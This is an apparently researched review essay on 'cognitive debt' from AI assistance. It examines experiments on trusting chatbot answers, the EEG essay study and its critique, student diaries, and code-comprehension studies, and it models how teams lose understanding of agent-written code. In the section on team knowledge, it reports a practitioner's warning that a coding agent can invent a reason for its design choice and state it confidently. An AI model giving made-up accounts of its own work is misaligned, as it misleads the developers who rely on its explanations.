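In the third, 450 people took part online. Some earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among participants who had neither the money nor the feedback. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell which one helped. Even so, the paid participants got only 46% of questions right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% when they had to answer without it.

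In the third experiment, people also rated their confidence in each answer. They were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong, so their confidence didn't help them notice when it had misled them. Still, the answers they felt surer of were somewhat more likely to be correct.

Shaw and Nave classify cases in which a person consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They call it surrender if the person adopted the chatbot's answer, and offloading if the person rejected it and answered correctly. By this count, 73% of cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. These labels are questionable because they depend on the final answer, whereas surrender and offloading differ in how much thinking a person does. Someone who worked on the bat-and-ball problem, reached 10 cents by herself and then saw ChatGPT give the same answer would be counted as surrendering. That probably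 happened fairly often, since people without the chatbot got more than half the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is better evidence because it accounts for the mistakes people make without the chatbot.

It may also have been reasonable to trust the chatbot. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy, and participants did not know that this one was rigged. A person who had always got good answers from ChatGPT had little reason to suspect it on a short arithmetic puzzle. This defence is weaker for participants who received feedback, because they could see that some of the answers they had adopted were wrong and still followed nearly 58% of the chatbot's wrong answers.

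Shaw and Nave think people stop checking because fluent, confident answers seem authoritative and so weaken the doubt that would otherwise make them pause and think. That is plausible, but the study did not test it, because the chatbot was fluent in every condition. A test would need a comparison chatbot that gave the same wrong answers hesitantly or in clumsy prose. Participants might instead have relied on ChatGPT's reputation, or just wanted to finish. People who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were generally more resistant, but Shaw and Nave only measured these traits and could not vary them.

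The experiments don't involve software tests either, and the closest parallel is the feedback in the third experiment. It came too late for people to change the answer they had just given, but they learned from it that the chatbot made mistakes and may have become more careful as a result. A developer whose tests keep passing gets no such warning, even if the code contains defects the tests miss.

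Storey uses Shaw and Nave's results on confidence to explain why cognitive debt can go unnoticed. If using AI makes people more confident regardless of whether the AI is right, a team may think it understands its system better than it does. This goes some way beyond the findings, since Shaw and Nave asked people how confident they were in their answers but did not test what they understood afterwards.

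### The essay-writing study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that gave cognitive debt its name, which examined what people retain after finishing their work. The 54 participants, mostly students at universities around Boston, wrote essays in three groups of 18, one using ChatGPT, one using a search engine and one using no tools. They had 20 minutes per essay, on questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, according to The Decoder's *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT*. Each group completed three sessions under the same condition. Eighteen people then returned for a fourth session, in which ChatGPT users wrote unaided and unaided writers used ChatGPT. The four sessions took place over four months.

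While the participants wrote, the researchers recorded their brains' electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). They then estimated connectivity, the degree to which the signals at different electrodes were statistically linked. They reported that connectivity was strongest among the people who wrote unaided and weakest in the ChatGPT group. In the fourth session, the connectivity of former ChatGPT users who now wrote unaided did not fully return to the level of people who had written unaided all along.

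The researchers also interviewed participants after they wrote. *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a blog summary of the study by Eleventh Hour Enthusiast, reports that 83% of the ChatGPT users failed to quote anything correctly from the essay they had just finished, while nearly everyone in the other two groups could do so easily. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays. Among participants who wrote unaided, 89% felt that their essay was fully their own, according to a newsletter also titled *Your Brain on ChatGPT*.

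The essay study drew wide attention and a detailed rebuttal. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a moderate effect. That chance of detection is a demanding standard, but the study had far fewer participants, with 54 overall and only 18 in the fourth session. Some comparisons between essay topics used only two to four essays per group.

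The critics' objections to the EEG analysis are more damaging. The analysis compares many pairs of electrodes, and some will differ between groups by chance. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 analyses without explaining how they selected them, and it is unclear how consistently they corrected for chance differences. They also counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT users had more significant connections than the unaided writers, and in some bands they had stronger connectivity than the search group. Even a real difference in connectivity could reflect a different strategy or lower motivation.

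The fourth session doesn't establish whether the effects last. Participants wrote on topics they had already written about, so familiarity might explain some of the results, and no comparison group wrote again on a familiar topic with the same tool. Stanković and colleagues also found that the paper's results and discussion sections give opposite results for quoting in this session.

The recall result from the earlier sessions holds up much better. The difference was large enough to detect in a small sample, and Stanković and colleagues accept that the ChatGPT users were significantly worse at quoting, but question what this means. A person can understand an argument without remembering any sentence of it, and AI-written sentences may be more complex and so harder to repeat. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants about the arguments in their essays, which would have been a better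 test of understanding, but did not report the answers. The ownership result may also be less interesting than it sounds, since participants who claimed less ownership could simply have been reporting accurately that they wrote less of their essays.

The search group also relied on an outside tool, yet its members could quote their essays as well as the people who wrote unaided. Stanković and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that using more outside help steadily increases cognitive debt. The result fits the narrower idea that people remember a text better when they choose the words themselves. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the groups also differed in other ways, such as how much time they spent reading rather than writing. It also did not show that ChatGPT damages anyone's brain or lastingly weakens their ability to think.

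### What users say about their own thinking

Surveys and diaries cover longer periods and more ordinary work. Oertel and colleagues describe a survey by Choudhuri and colleagues in which students who routinely used AI because they trusted it reported less reflection, less need to understand things and less critical thinking. Delegating may have made these students less reflective, but students who never enjoyed working things out may also delegate more. A survey taken at a single time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

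*Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden. The students spent eight weeks building an app in teams and could use AI as they wished. Some described pasting an entire layout file into ChatGPT, asking for a change and using whatever came back. Some added code that seemed to work without checking it further, and the errors appeared only when the program ran. One student's AI-written code worked well at first, but when the student later tried to change it, even the simplest syntax was hard to understand.

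Several diaries fit the account of learning from errors. Ahmad concludes that students who relied on AI for a long time spent less effort reading documentation, tracing the logic of the code and working through errors by hand. One student called ChatGPT "a crutch that I tried my hardest to avoid." Ahmad also points out that checking AI output requires knowledge, while students often turn to AI because they lack it. Those who most need to check the output are therefore the least able to, and they miss a chance to learn each time they accept an answer without working through it.

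Other students used the same tools to learn. They asked for explanations of errors in their own code, or discovered functions they hadn't known about. One student rewrote AI-generated code and made sure they understood it before using it. Delegation therefore doesn't leave everyone with the same gap in understanding. What people ask for and what they do with the answer probably matter a great deal. But the students chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn from the start.

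Evidence from people in paid work, such as Wu and colleagues' survey of users of AI coding tools, is also mostly self-reported. Tavantzis and colleagues gathered practitioners' accounts from blogs and similar sites, and acknowledge that people who write such posts may be unusually enthusiastic or sceptical about AI. They therefore describe patterns in the accounts without reporting how common each one is.

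Self-reports are good evidence of what people have noticed, such as accepting code to save time or struggling to change it later, but poor evidence of how well they understand something. A person who doesn't know that a program sends duplicate texts to parents cannot report that gap in a survey. Shaw and Nave's participants also felt more confident with AI even when it had misled them. Surveys might therefore underestimate the problem. They could also exaggerate it if people who have read that AI makes them lazy start to blame it for ordinary forgetfulness.

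Records of what people do avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on people's opinions of their own understanding. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the problems that AI could easily answer for them. They also did worse on later supervised questions, which tested what they had retained and could do without help, and this loss lasted. Nobody randomly assigned these students to use ChatGPT, so other changes in how they studied may have contributed.

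## Experiments on how well people understand code an AI wrote

People cannot report gaps in their understanding that they don't know about, so several research groups have tested understanding directly. In a typical experiment, people write a short program with or without AI, then answer questions or do tasks that require understanding it. The AI users usually finish more of the program but understand less of it. The size of the difference in understanding depends on what the researchers compared and what they counted as understanding, and two small experiments found no clear difference.

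### Finding planted errors

Oertel and colleagues planted errors in code and timed how long people took to find them. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each received three short Java tasks: removing the last line break from a piece of text, converting percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each task required a single method, a named block of code that does one job. Every participant solved one task by hand and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition and had participants revise any solution that failed its tests.

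The experimenter then planted four errors in each of the participant's two programs, for example by changing a plus to a minus or reversing an "if" condition. The third program, which the participant had never seen, already contained five errors. All the altered programs still ran, so participants had to find the errors by reading the code.

| | Own code | AI-assisted code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
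| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The times are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for factors such as experience and task order, and limits the influence of a few very slow searches. The raw averages are longer, at 37.1, 60.4 and 108.5 seconds. Oertel and colleagues accidentally reverse the comparison between self-written and unseen code in one sentence, but their tables are consistent.

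By this measure, people clearly understood AI-assisted code much better than code they had never seen. They understood it somewhat worse than code they had written, though this difference is less certain. People needed an estimated 22% less time per error in their own code than in AI-assisted code, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 38%.

The chatbot's weakness may have helped its users learn. For privacy reasons, Oertel and colleagues ran a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, on their own computers, and they switched off its reasoning mode to make it faster. When they tried it on the grading task beforehand, its first attempt failed all ten times. Participants given that task therefore usually had to work out what was wrong. A stronger model would have spared them this work, but they might have understood less as a result. Oertel and colleagues point out it might also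 write code closer to what people expect.

When participants used the chatbot, they spent about ten minutes less on programming and only half a minute more on the later search for errors, but they missed about one more error for every three programs. A missed error in an invoice calculator could easily waste more than ten minutes, but for a program this small the loss of understanding did little harm. However, the participants searched each program only once, whereas a developer may have to return to the same code many times.

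The test partly measured memory. When participants explained how they had found each error, they said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors in their own programs and 34% of those in AI-assisted ones. Oertel and colleagues accept that they may have measured recall as much as comprehension, and argue that both contribute to cognitive debt. Recall and comprehension may last for different lengths of time. A developer could soon forget whether a line used "greater than" or "greater than or equal to" but remember for years why large orders get a discount.

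Five participants thought the mistakes they made while programming helped them later. One said they had "already made the mistakes, and then you knew what to look out for." This supports the idea that people learn a program partly by making mistakes, but it is only the participants' own explanation. Oertel and colleagues did not compare people who had made many mistakes with people who had made few.

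### Recognising and explaining one's own code

An agent can take over more of the work than a chatbot because it edits the files itself. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students at two American colleges to build a web game, a tic-tac-toe variant on a five-by-five board. They randomly assigned each student either an agent or a restricted chatbot. The chatbot could not see the student's code, and they instructed it to refuse to build the game and to offer only syntax help and generic snippets a few lines long.

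Both groups therefore had some AI help. Balepur and colleagues chose this comparison partly because people in such experiments often use ChatGPT even when the rules forbid it. Their results show how students who can hand the writing over to AI compare with students who have to do most of it themselves, but not how either group compares with students working without AI.

Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own code and could see only the snippets of it included in the questions. An AI model tailored the questions to each student's program, and the researchers found few faults in the samples they checked.

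| What the questions asked | Agent users | Restricted-chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

When asked which of two snippets came from their own code, the agent users did not do much better than the 50% expected from guessing. This task showed the largest difference in the experiment, but perhaps the least important one, because the two snippets did the same thing and a student could understand the program well without knowing which version was in it. The agent users also did much worse on the questions about purpose, which are closer to what a developer needs to know.

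The last row shows that the two groups did equally well on predictions. This counts against a simple conclusion that agents harm understanding, because a mental model is supposed to let a person predict what a system will do. However, each student answered only three prediction questions, and Balepur and colleagues suspect that the questions were too easy. They also suggest that agent users may understand how the website behaves without understanding the code behind it. Such a user could notice that the game had declared the wrong winner but might struggle to find out why.

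In a final task, the students had 20 minutes to add another way to win, colours for the symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot this time, and the groups did about equally well. The agent users started with more complete games, which made the additions easier, but they understood those games less. Balepur and colleagues estimated the two effects separately and found that the effects were similar in size and cancelled out.

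That analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, because the researchers could not randomly assign how complete a student's game was or how well the student understood it. The agent users also had only a five-minute warm-up with a chatbot that the others had been using all along. Still, a project manager could reasonably take some comfort from the finding that agent users knew less about their programs but were not measurably worse at extending them.

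*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with ordinary web search. The participants were 59 undergraduates at an Australian university, nearly all with a year or less of experience programming in C. They had 30 minutes to complete three unfinished pieces of C code. They then answered ten open questions from memory, and the markers who scored their answers did not know which tool each student had used. The analysis covers 55 of the students.

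The ChatGPT users earned 89% of the marks for their code, compared with 69% for the others. On the questions, the ChatGPT users scored 41% and the others 53%. When they answered the same questions 48 hours later, the scores were 39% and 52%. The gap had opened by the end of the session, and Bergh and colleagues found no sign that either group forgot faster after that. But answering the questions once may have helped both groups remember the material, so students without that practice might have forgotten more.

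For one question, students had to recall a line of code they had submitted. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the web-search group did so accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT users, a result similar to the essay writers' difficulty quoting their own essays. Two days later, the gap had narrowed to 65% and 45%. But the share of ChatGPT users who could not recall any line had grown from 24% to 41%, while it stayed at 4% in the web-search group.

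The web-search group also spent longer on the task, about 24 minutes compared with 16. Bergh and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of thinking harder from the effect of spending more time with the material. The tool still affected recall in either case, because saving time is part of what it does. But if the shorter time explains the gap in recall, spending some of the saved minutes reading the AI's code could close it.

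The score also partly measures general programming knowledge, because the questions covered programming concepts as well as details of participants' own solutions.

In a larger experiment, reported in *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues analysed results from 69 people in Italy, Spain and Switzerland: 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each person did one programming task with any AI tools they liked and a different one without AI, with up to 75 minutes for each. Some tasks involved writing a new program, such as one that keeps a list of gift ideas, and others involved changing an existing one, such as a game of Snake.

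With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task, but the median share of correct answers to questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. This drop is modest, but the questions may have been too easy to show a larger one, since at least half the participants answered all of them correctly after working without AI. People who complete twice as much also tend to have more code to understand, so some of the drop could be due to the amount of code rather than who wrote it. Bergh and colleagues' comparison has the same problem.

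The people in these experiments were partly aware of the gaps in their understanding. Balepur and colleagues' agent users said they understood their code less well than chatbot users did, and across both groups, students' ratings of their own understanding accounted for about a third of the variation in their scores. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants who rated themselves higher also tended to find errors faster. These results make cognitive debt look less hidden than Storey feared when she drew on Shaw and Nave's results. But 18 of the 33 people whose ratings Oertel and colleagues analysed gave the same rating to their own code and the AI-assisted code. Awareness also doesn't necessarily change behaviour, because Balepur and colleagues' students still preferred the agent to the chatbot.

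### Learning a new library

A developer may need to understand the tools her program relies on as well as the program itself. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar Python library. They randomly assigned some to use AI while learning, then quizzed everyone without AI.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the developers who had used AI scored 17% lower, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. On average they learned less, and they did not finish significantly faster. By contrast, programming time fell by about 40% for Oertel and colleagues' participants.

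Balepur and colleagues distinguish this kind of learning, which people can use in other projects, from understanding one's own code. The two overlap when a team has just adopted a library. For example, a developer who has not learned how the library handles errors may approve code that handles them wrongly, and her ignorance of the library is then part of her cognitive debt on the program.

AI assistance can improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Most of the gain remained a week later. The same paper also describes trials, with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help improved people's immediate performance but lowered their later unaided performance. These results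 may be compatible if the effect of AI assistance depends on the kind of help people ask for.

### Experiments that found no clear gap

Most professional programming involves changing a program that already exists. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added two features to a sports website of about 3,800 lines, which none of them had seen before. They added one feature without AI and the other with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside the editor, and had 30 minutes for each. After each feature, they answered questions about how the existing code worked.

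With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the work in about half the time, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores were 48% with Copilot and 52% without it. Eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher, and a difference this small could easily be chance.

The experiment could also easily have missed a real effect. Fifteen people are too few to reliably detect a drop as large as the one Oertel and colleagues found. Every student also worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the website by the time they used Copilot. Qiao and colleagues point out that this familiarity should have raised the Copilot scores, which could have masked a loss. Fatigue, however, might have lowered those scores. The result does show that getting much more done did not bring a comparable gain in understanding.

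On the comprehension tests, students whose output improved most with Copilot tended to get worse at predicting what would happen if someone removed a piece of code, but better at knowing what to change and where. Neither tendency was statistically significant after Qiao and colleagues corrected for testing several categories. The scores suggest, but do not establish, that Copilot users know where to make a change without knowing what else it would affect.

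Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, used an even larger program, an online shop with nearly 250 files. They asked 21 students to add a way for new users to register, randomly assigning each student to use either ChatGPT or ordinary web resources. All the students then added a login feature without outside help. The second task resembled the first, so students who had understood their first solution could apply what they had learned. After each task, the students sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and judged statements about the code.

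According to Oertel and colleagues, the experiment showed no major difference in comprehension between students with and without AI. Qiao and colleagues cite the experiment in support of their own result, but Alakmeh and colleagues, who include Storey, argue that the averages hid substantial differences in what students understood and could do. They describe three types of developer. Self-sufficient developers understood, planned and made the changes themselves. Understanding-gated developers formed their own idea of the system and made their own plan, but relied on AI to carry it out. AI-steered developers did well with AI but understood little and struggled without it.

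These types usefully describe how people work, but they are weak evidence that relying on AI reduces understanding. Alakmeh and colleagues built them partly from the questionnaires and performance data, so the types were likely to differ in comprehension and performance. Some AI-steered developers may also have known less about web programming from the start and relied on ChatGPT for that reason. With 21 students across three types, a few individuals can change the results a lot.

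Both null results come from tests of how well people understood a large program someone else had written. In the experiments by Oertel, Balepur, Bergh and Martin-Lopez, the questions or planted errors mostly concerned code the participants had just produced. This may help explain the different results. A person who writes 70 lines by hand probably knows them well, but someone who works on a 3,800-line program for half an hour learns only a small part of it, with or without AI. No experiment has tested this explanation by asking the same people about both kinds of code.

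### What seems to make a difference

People who use the same tool can differ widely in how well they understand the code, and one likely reason is what they ask the tool to do. Oertel and colleagues measured how many words participants copied from the task description into their prompts, and how many lines of the final program came from the chatbot. People who copied more, or used more of the chatbot's lines, took longer to find errors later, and those who did both were slowest. Oertel and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.

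Balepur and colleagues found a similar pattern. Nearly all the agent users copied the game's requirements into a prompt at some point, and those who did averaged 65% on the comprehension test. Nine students also turned requirements into technical instructions, such as specifying which element of the page should show a message, and they scored 74%. To write such an instruction, a student has to know something about how the code is organised.

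How students accepted the agent's changes may also matter. Six students sometimes sent their next prompt without reviewing the last changes, which accepted those changes automatically, and they scored 62%. Seven students who accepted changes one file at a time scored 78%, still below the chatbot group's average. Those seven had also done better on a programming quiz before the experiment, but the pattern remained after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this.

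In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, the students who understood the website best kept switching between writing code and viewing it. The eight highest scorers went back to view the code right after a change about 11 times on average, while the other seven did so about twice. The lower scorers spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the higher scorers, so reading what the AI produced may not have been enough by itself to understand the program.

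The evidence on whether asking for explanations helps is mixed. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their participants and found that those who stayed engaged with the material kept more of what they learned than those who delegated. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains were largest among people who had the assistant explain concepts, while people who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. But the six students who asked Balepur and colleagues' agent to explain the code scored 64%, lower than those who used any other kind of prompt. One asked it to explain the whole project before starting, perhaps because the student was already lost.

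Asking for hints can also take too long. One participant in Bergh and colleagues' study tried to use ChatGPT as a tutor, asking for questions and next steps rather than solutions. The conversation kept returning to the same points, and the student ran out of time on the second task and never started the third. Of the 29 ChatGPT users in the analysis, 15 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution, while the other 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and colleagues did not compare how much these two groups remembered.

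In Balepur and colleagues' study, students with more prior skill, as measured by the earlier quiz, understood their code better in both groups. They also built more complete games in the chatbot group, but not in the agent group, because nearly everyone's game there was good. A teacher or manager who looks only at the finished program therefore cannot tell which agent users understand it.

In Oertel and colleagues' study, participants who rated themselves as better programmers found errors faster. Among people with the same self-rated skill, those with more years of professional experience were slightly slower. The second result is strange, and with only 35 participants it may not mean much.

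None of these experiments randomly assigned people to paste prompts, check their code often or review changes one file at a time. Curious or capable people may check more and also understand more, even if checking doesn't cause the understanding. The adjustments for earlier quiz scores solve only part of this problem. Grinschgl and colleagues solved it in their copying experiments by forcing some students to offload as much as possible. Researchers could do the same with programming by randomly choosing half of the agent users and requiring them to approve each file separately.

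### What short tasks can say about long-lived systems

Most of the participants were students working alone, for no more than a couple of hours, on programs they would never need again, so they had little reason to study the code. Only 16% of Balepur and colleagues' students said they had expected to have to extend theirs. A developer who knows she will be responsible for a payment system next year may read an agent's code more carefully, and in that respect the experiments could exaggerate the problem.

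They could understate it in other respects, because a single method is small enough to work out again in a few minutes, even for someone who has forgotten it. Three of Oertel and colleagues' participants saw little or no difference between AI-written and self-written code in tasks this small, but expected a bigger difference in larger programs. That seems likely, because a developer working on a large program has to know how distant parts affect one another and cannot reread them all for every change. But the experiments that used larger programs found no clear gap, so the evidence does not yet confirm that expectation.

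The experiments on people's own code don't show how long the advantage of writing by hand lasts, because the longest delay in any of them was 48 hours. Developers also forget code they wrote by hand, and after a year they may remember no more of it than they would of an agent's code. The advantage should fade if people mainly lose their memory for the exact wording, but it could last much longer if they lose the reasons for the design. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people again months later. Balepur and colleagues suggest giving developers a comprehension test after every few projects, which would also show whether small gaps add up.

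The tools in these experiments are weaker than the ones developers were using by the autumn of 2026. Oertel and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, among other models, for the more complex code in their own study, while their participants had only a small model in a chat window. In these experiments, only Balepur and colleagues tested an agent that edits files, and they built it on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Current agents produce more code per request and need fewer corrections, which gives developers less reason to look at the code. They may also write clearer code. In Balepur and colleagues' data, agent users understood their programs better when the code was shorter and had fewer comments, though this too was only a correlation.

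Developers who have used AI also rarely have to work without it afterwards, but the experiments mostly tested people's understanding without AI or with only a restricted chatbot. Such tests are right for measuring whether a developer can judge an agent's work, because she needs some understanding that does not come from the agent. They are a weaker measure of whether she could change the code later, since she would probably have the agent's help. None of these experiments compared how well people could later change AI-written and self-written code with an agent's full help.

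On a team, the alternative to AI-written code is often code that a colleague wrote. A developer who inherits a colleague's program is in the position of Oertel and colleagues' participants when they read unseen code and found only two thirds of the errors. She might well understand the program better if she had produced it with a chatbot. But she can ask the colleague, who probably understands it best. If an agent wrote the program, the team may have no such person to ask.

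## How the gap grows in teams and laboratories

Experiments on AI-written code have tested people's understanding within two days after they finished a small program. A team keeps adding to its program for years, while its members forget things and leave. Whether the team's gap in understanding grows depends on how fast it produces code, how fast people come to understand that code, and how fast their understanding fades.

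### A simple model of the gap

The following model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured all three rates in a real team. Suppose a team starts a new program with a coding agent. The program's size, S, grows at the output rate P. The amount of code that somebody on the team understands, U, grows at the reading rate r, and each week the team forgets a fraction f of it. In symbols:

dS/dt = P

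dU/dt = r − fU

At first the team has little to forget, so U rises by almost r lines a week. As U grows, the team forgets more each week, until it forgets as many lines as it learns by reading. This happens when fU = r, so U levels off at r/f. S has no such limit and keeps growing.

Suppose the agent writes P = 10,000 lines a week, and the team reads r = 6,000 of them and forgets f = 5% of what it understands each week. The team's understanding then levels off at 6,000/0.05 = 120,000 lines. If the program starts from nothing, U after t weeks is 120,000 × (1 − e^(−0.05t)). After ten weeks, S is 100,000 lines and U is about 47,000, which leaves a gap of about 53,000. If the team reads only new code, the gap consists of code that nobody has read and code that somebody has read and forgotten.

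| Time | Lines written | Lines understood | Gap | Never read | Read but forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 100,000 | 47,000 | 53,000 | 40,000 | 13,000 |
| 1 year | 520,000 | 111,000 | 409,000 | 208,000 | 201,000 |
| 2 years | 1,040,000 | 119,000 | 921,000 | 416,000 | 505,000 |

Early on, most of the gap is code the team has not read, but after two years more than half is code it has forgotten. Even if the team read all 10,000 new lines each week, forgetting would make its understanding level off at 200,000 lines, about a fifth of the code written in two years.

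Even a team that wrote 2,000 lines a week by hand, and understood every one, would eventually fall behind, because its understanding would level off at 40,000 lines. But an agent lets a team raise its output much more easily than its reading rate. If output doubles and nothing else changes, the gap after ten weeks nearly triples, to about 153,000 lines.

In practice the rates also affect one another. When an agent edits old files, some of what people know about them goes out of date, which has the same effect as forgetting. Agents may also write code that takes longer to read. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build AI agents for software engineering. Most of them also used such agents in their daily work. One said that agents keep adding conditions and helper functions instead of reorganising existing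 code, so some functions become extremely long. Another found the same thousand lines in two places because the agent had left the old version in, and readers had to understand both. Understanding can go out of date even when the code doesn't change. If a product runs on another company's AI model, an update to that model can change how the product behaves.

Lines of code are a crude measure of the gap. One line can contain a tax rule that took weeks to agree on, while a thousand lines may only list the names of cities. At one organisation in Lyu and colleagues' study, AI-generated code had grown from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, but the interviewee could not say what the extra lines were worth. A team could also close part of the gap without learning anything, by deleting duplicated code.

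A team also doesn't need to understand all its code equally well. A gap of 200 lines that calculate people's pay may be more serious than a gap of 53,000 lines of test data and page layouts. The model therefore illustrates how comprehension debt, in Osmani's sense, builds up, but it doesn't measure how much the poorly understood code matters.

### How teams lose shared understanding

The model also represents the team as one person. In a real team, it matters who understands which code, and whether the others know whom to ask. Tavantzis and colleagues collected 76 sources, mostly articles and blog posts by practitioners, and many of these describe a breakdown in how colleagues usually share knowledge.

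A developer who reviews a colleague's code looks for faults, but she also learns how that part of the program works and can ask why it works that way. One practitioner wrote that review used to be "a conversation between developers" and had become a check on generated code. Another argued that when there is too much code to review closely, teams usually settle for shallower reviews.

The conversation also suffers if the author can't answer the reviewer's questions. Suppose a reviewer asks why the clinic's program looks up the next day's appointments in the afternoon. If an agent made that choice, the author may have to ask the agent, and one source warns that an agent can invent a reason and state it confidently. Still, review has never been a perfect way to spread knowledge. Tavantzis and colleagues cite a study in which 42% of review comments contained suggestions without explanation.

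Teams also rely on knowing who knows what. A developer who finds a strange rule in the refund code can usually look up who wrote it and ask them. When an agent writes the code, the person named on the change may only have submitted it, and one practitioner pointed out that it is no longer safe to assume this person understands it. People may also have fewer reasons to talk. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that AI now let everyone work on every part of a product, so they sometimes did not need to collaborate at all.

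Knowledge can then become concentrated in a few people. Practitioners described small groups that handle all the work requiring deep knowledge of the system, such as changes to security-sensitive code. This concentration probably reinforces itself, because engineers avoid the parts of a system they no longer trust and learn little about them, so the next difficult job goes to the same experts. When one of these experts leaves, the team loses a large part of its understanding at once, rather than the steady 5% a week in the model.

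The reasons for a decision can disappear sooner still. One practitioner compared the end of an agent's session to the departure of a senior engineer, except that the engineer's understanding survives in her memory, notes and old messages, while the agent's context is lost. This overstates the loss a little, because a team can save the agent's transcripts, though somebody then has to read them and pick out the reasons that matter. The next agent to work on the code may lack those reasons too. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees would ask a developer why she had written something a certain way, but observed that "the model has no way to ask."

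These accounts come largely from people with direct experience, and many of them agree. Tavantzis and colleagues gave more weight to themes that appeared in several independent sources or came with concrete examples, and they excluded posts that merely restated Storey's position. But the sources are not fully independent. More of them appeared in March 2026 than in any other month, just after Storey's blog post had spread the term, and Storey co-wrote the review. Eleven were articles by companies or vendors.

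The review is therefore good evidence that practitioners recognise these problems and describe them in similar ways, but not of how common the problems are or how much AI contributed to them. For example, one writer claims that a ten-minute fix becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. This is plausible but may be rare.

The students in Ahmad's study wrote their diaries during the project. Teams of four to six built their apps in four two-week rounds, adding features such as a login, a mood tracker and a step counter. Code that a student accepted without understanding in one round could therefore become an obstacle in the next. Ahmad identified four patterns that increased the debt. Students accepted code as a black box, used a chatbot that could not see the rest of the project, depended on AI for so long that their own understanding stayed shallow, and failed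 to check the output.

Chatbots that could not see the project often returned code that suited the pasted fragment but not the team's database. Students then had to adapt the code but often did not understand the project well enough to do so. This cause may matter less now that coding agents read a project's files themselves. One student found that Gemini, which was built into the programming software, gave better-informed advice than ChatGPT because it had access to the project.

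The students had less reason to hide their shortcuts because the diaries did not count towards their grades. But Ahmad did not test what the teams understood, and had no comparison group that worked without AI. So the diaries can show how a gap might grow from one round to the next, but not how large it became or how much smaller it would have been without AI.

### Handing repairs back to the agent

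Ahmad argues that these patterns reinforce one another, because students who depend on AI learn less and so become worse at catching its errors. Lyu and colleagues found signs of a similar loop in how professionals repair code.

The loop begins when agents produce more code than people can review. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up on reading them. Another's team had a backlog of unreviewed pull requests. As long as the code works, the team builds on it. Then a bug appears, and nobody understands the code well enough to find the cause. One interviewee said that people then ask the AI to analyse and fix the bug, and they run regression tests to check that existing features still work.

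If a team hands a bug to an AI and the tests pass, the bug is gone, but the team has skipped the diagnosis that would have taught someone how the code works. The fix has also changed the code, so what people knew about it may be out of date. They will find the next bug harder to diagnose, which gives them more reason to hand it to the AI.

The tests are the weakest part of this process, since they cover only what somebody thought to test. Suppose a mother complains to the clinic that she got two identical texts about her two children's appointments. The agent limits each phone number to one text a day, and all the existing tests pass. But if her children next have appointments at ten and at three on the same day, she is reminded only of the first. A developer who had worked out why there were two texts would probably have kept both and added the children's names.

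Some of the interviewees knew they were taking on this kind of debt, although Osmani argues that it usually grows without anyone choosing it. One compared AI-generated code to a landmine that might eventually explode, and said, "I have to keep moving forward." Another said that the trouble comes later, when you want to reorganise the code and have no way to begin.

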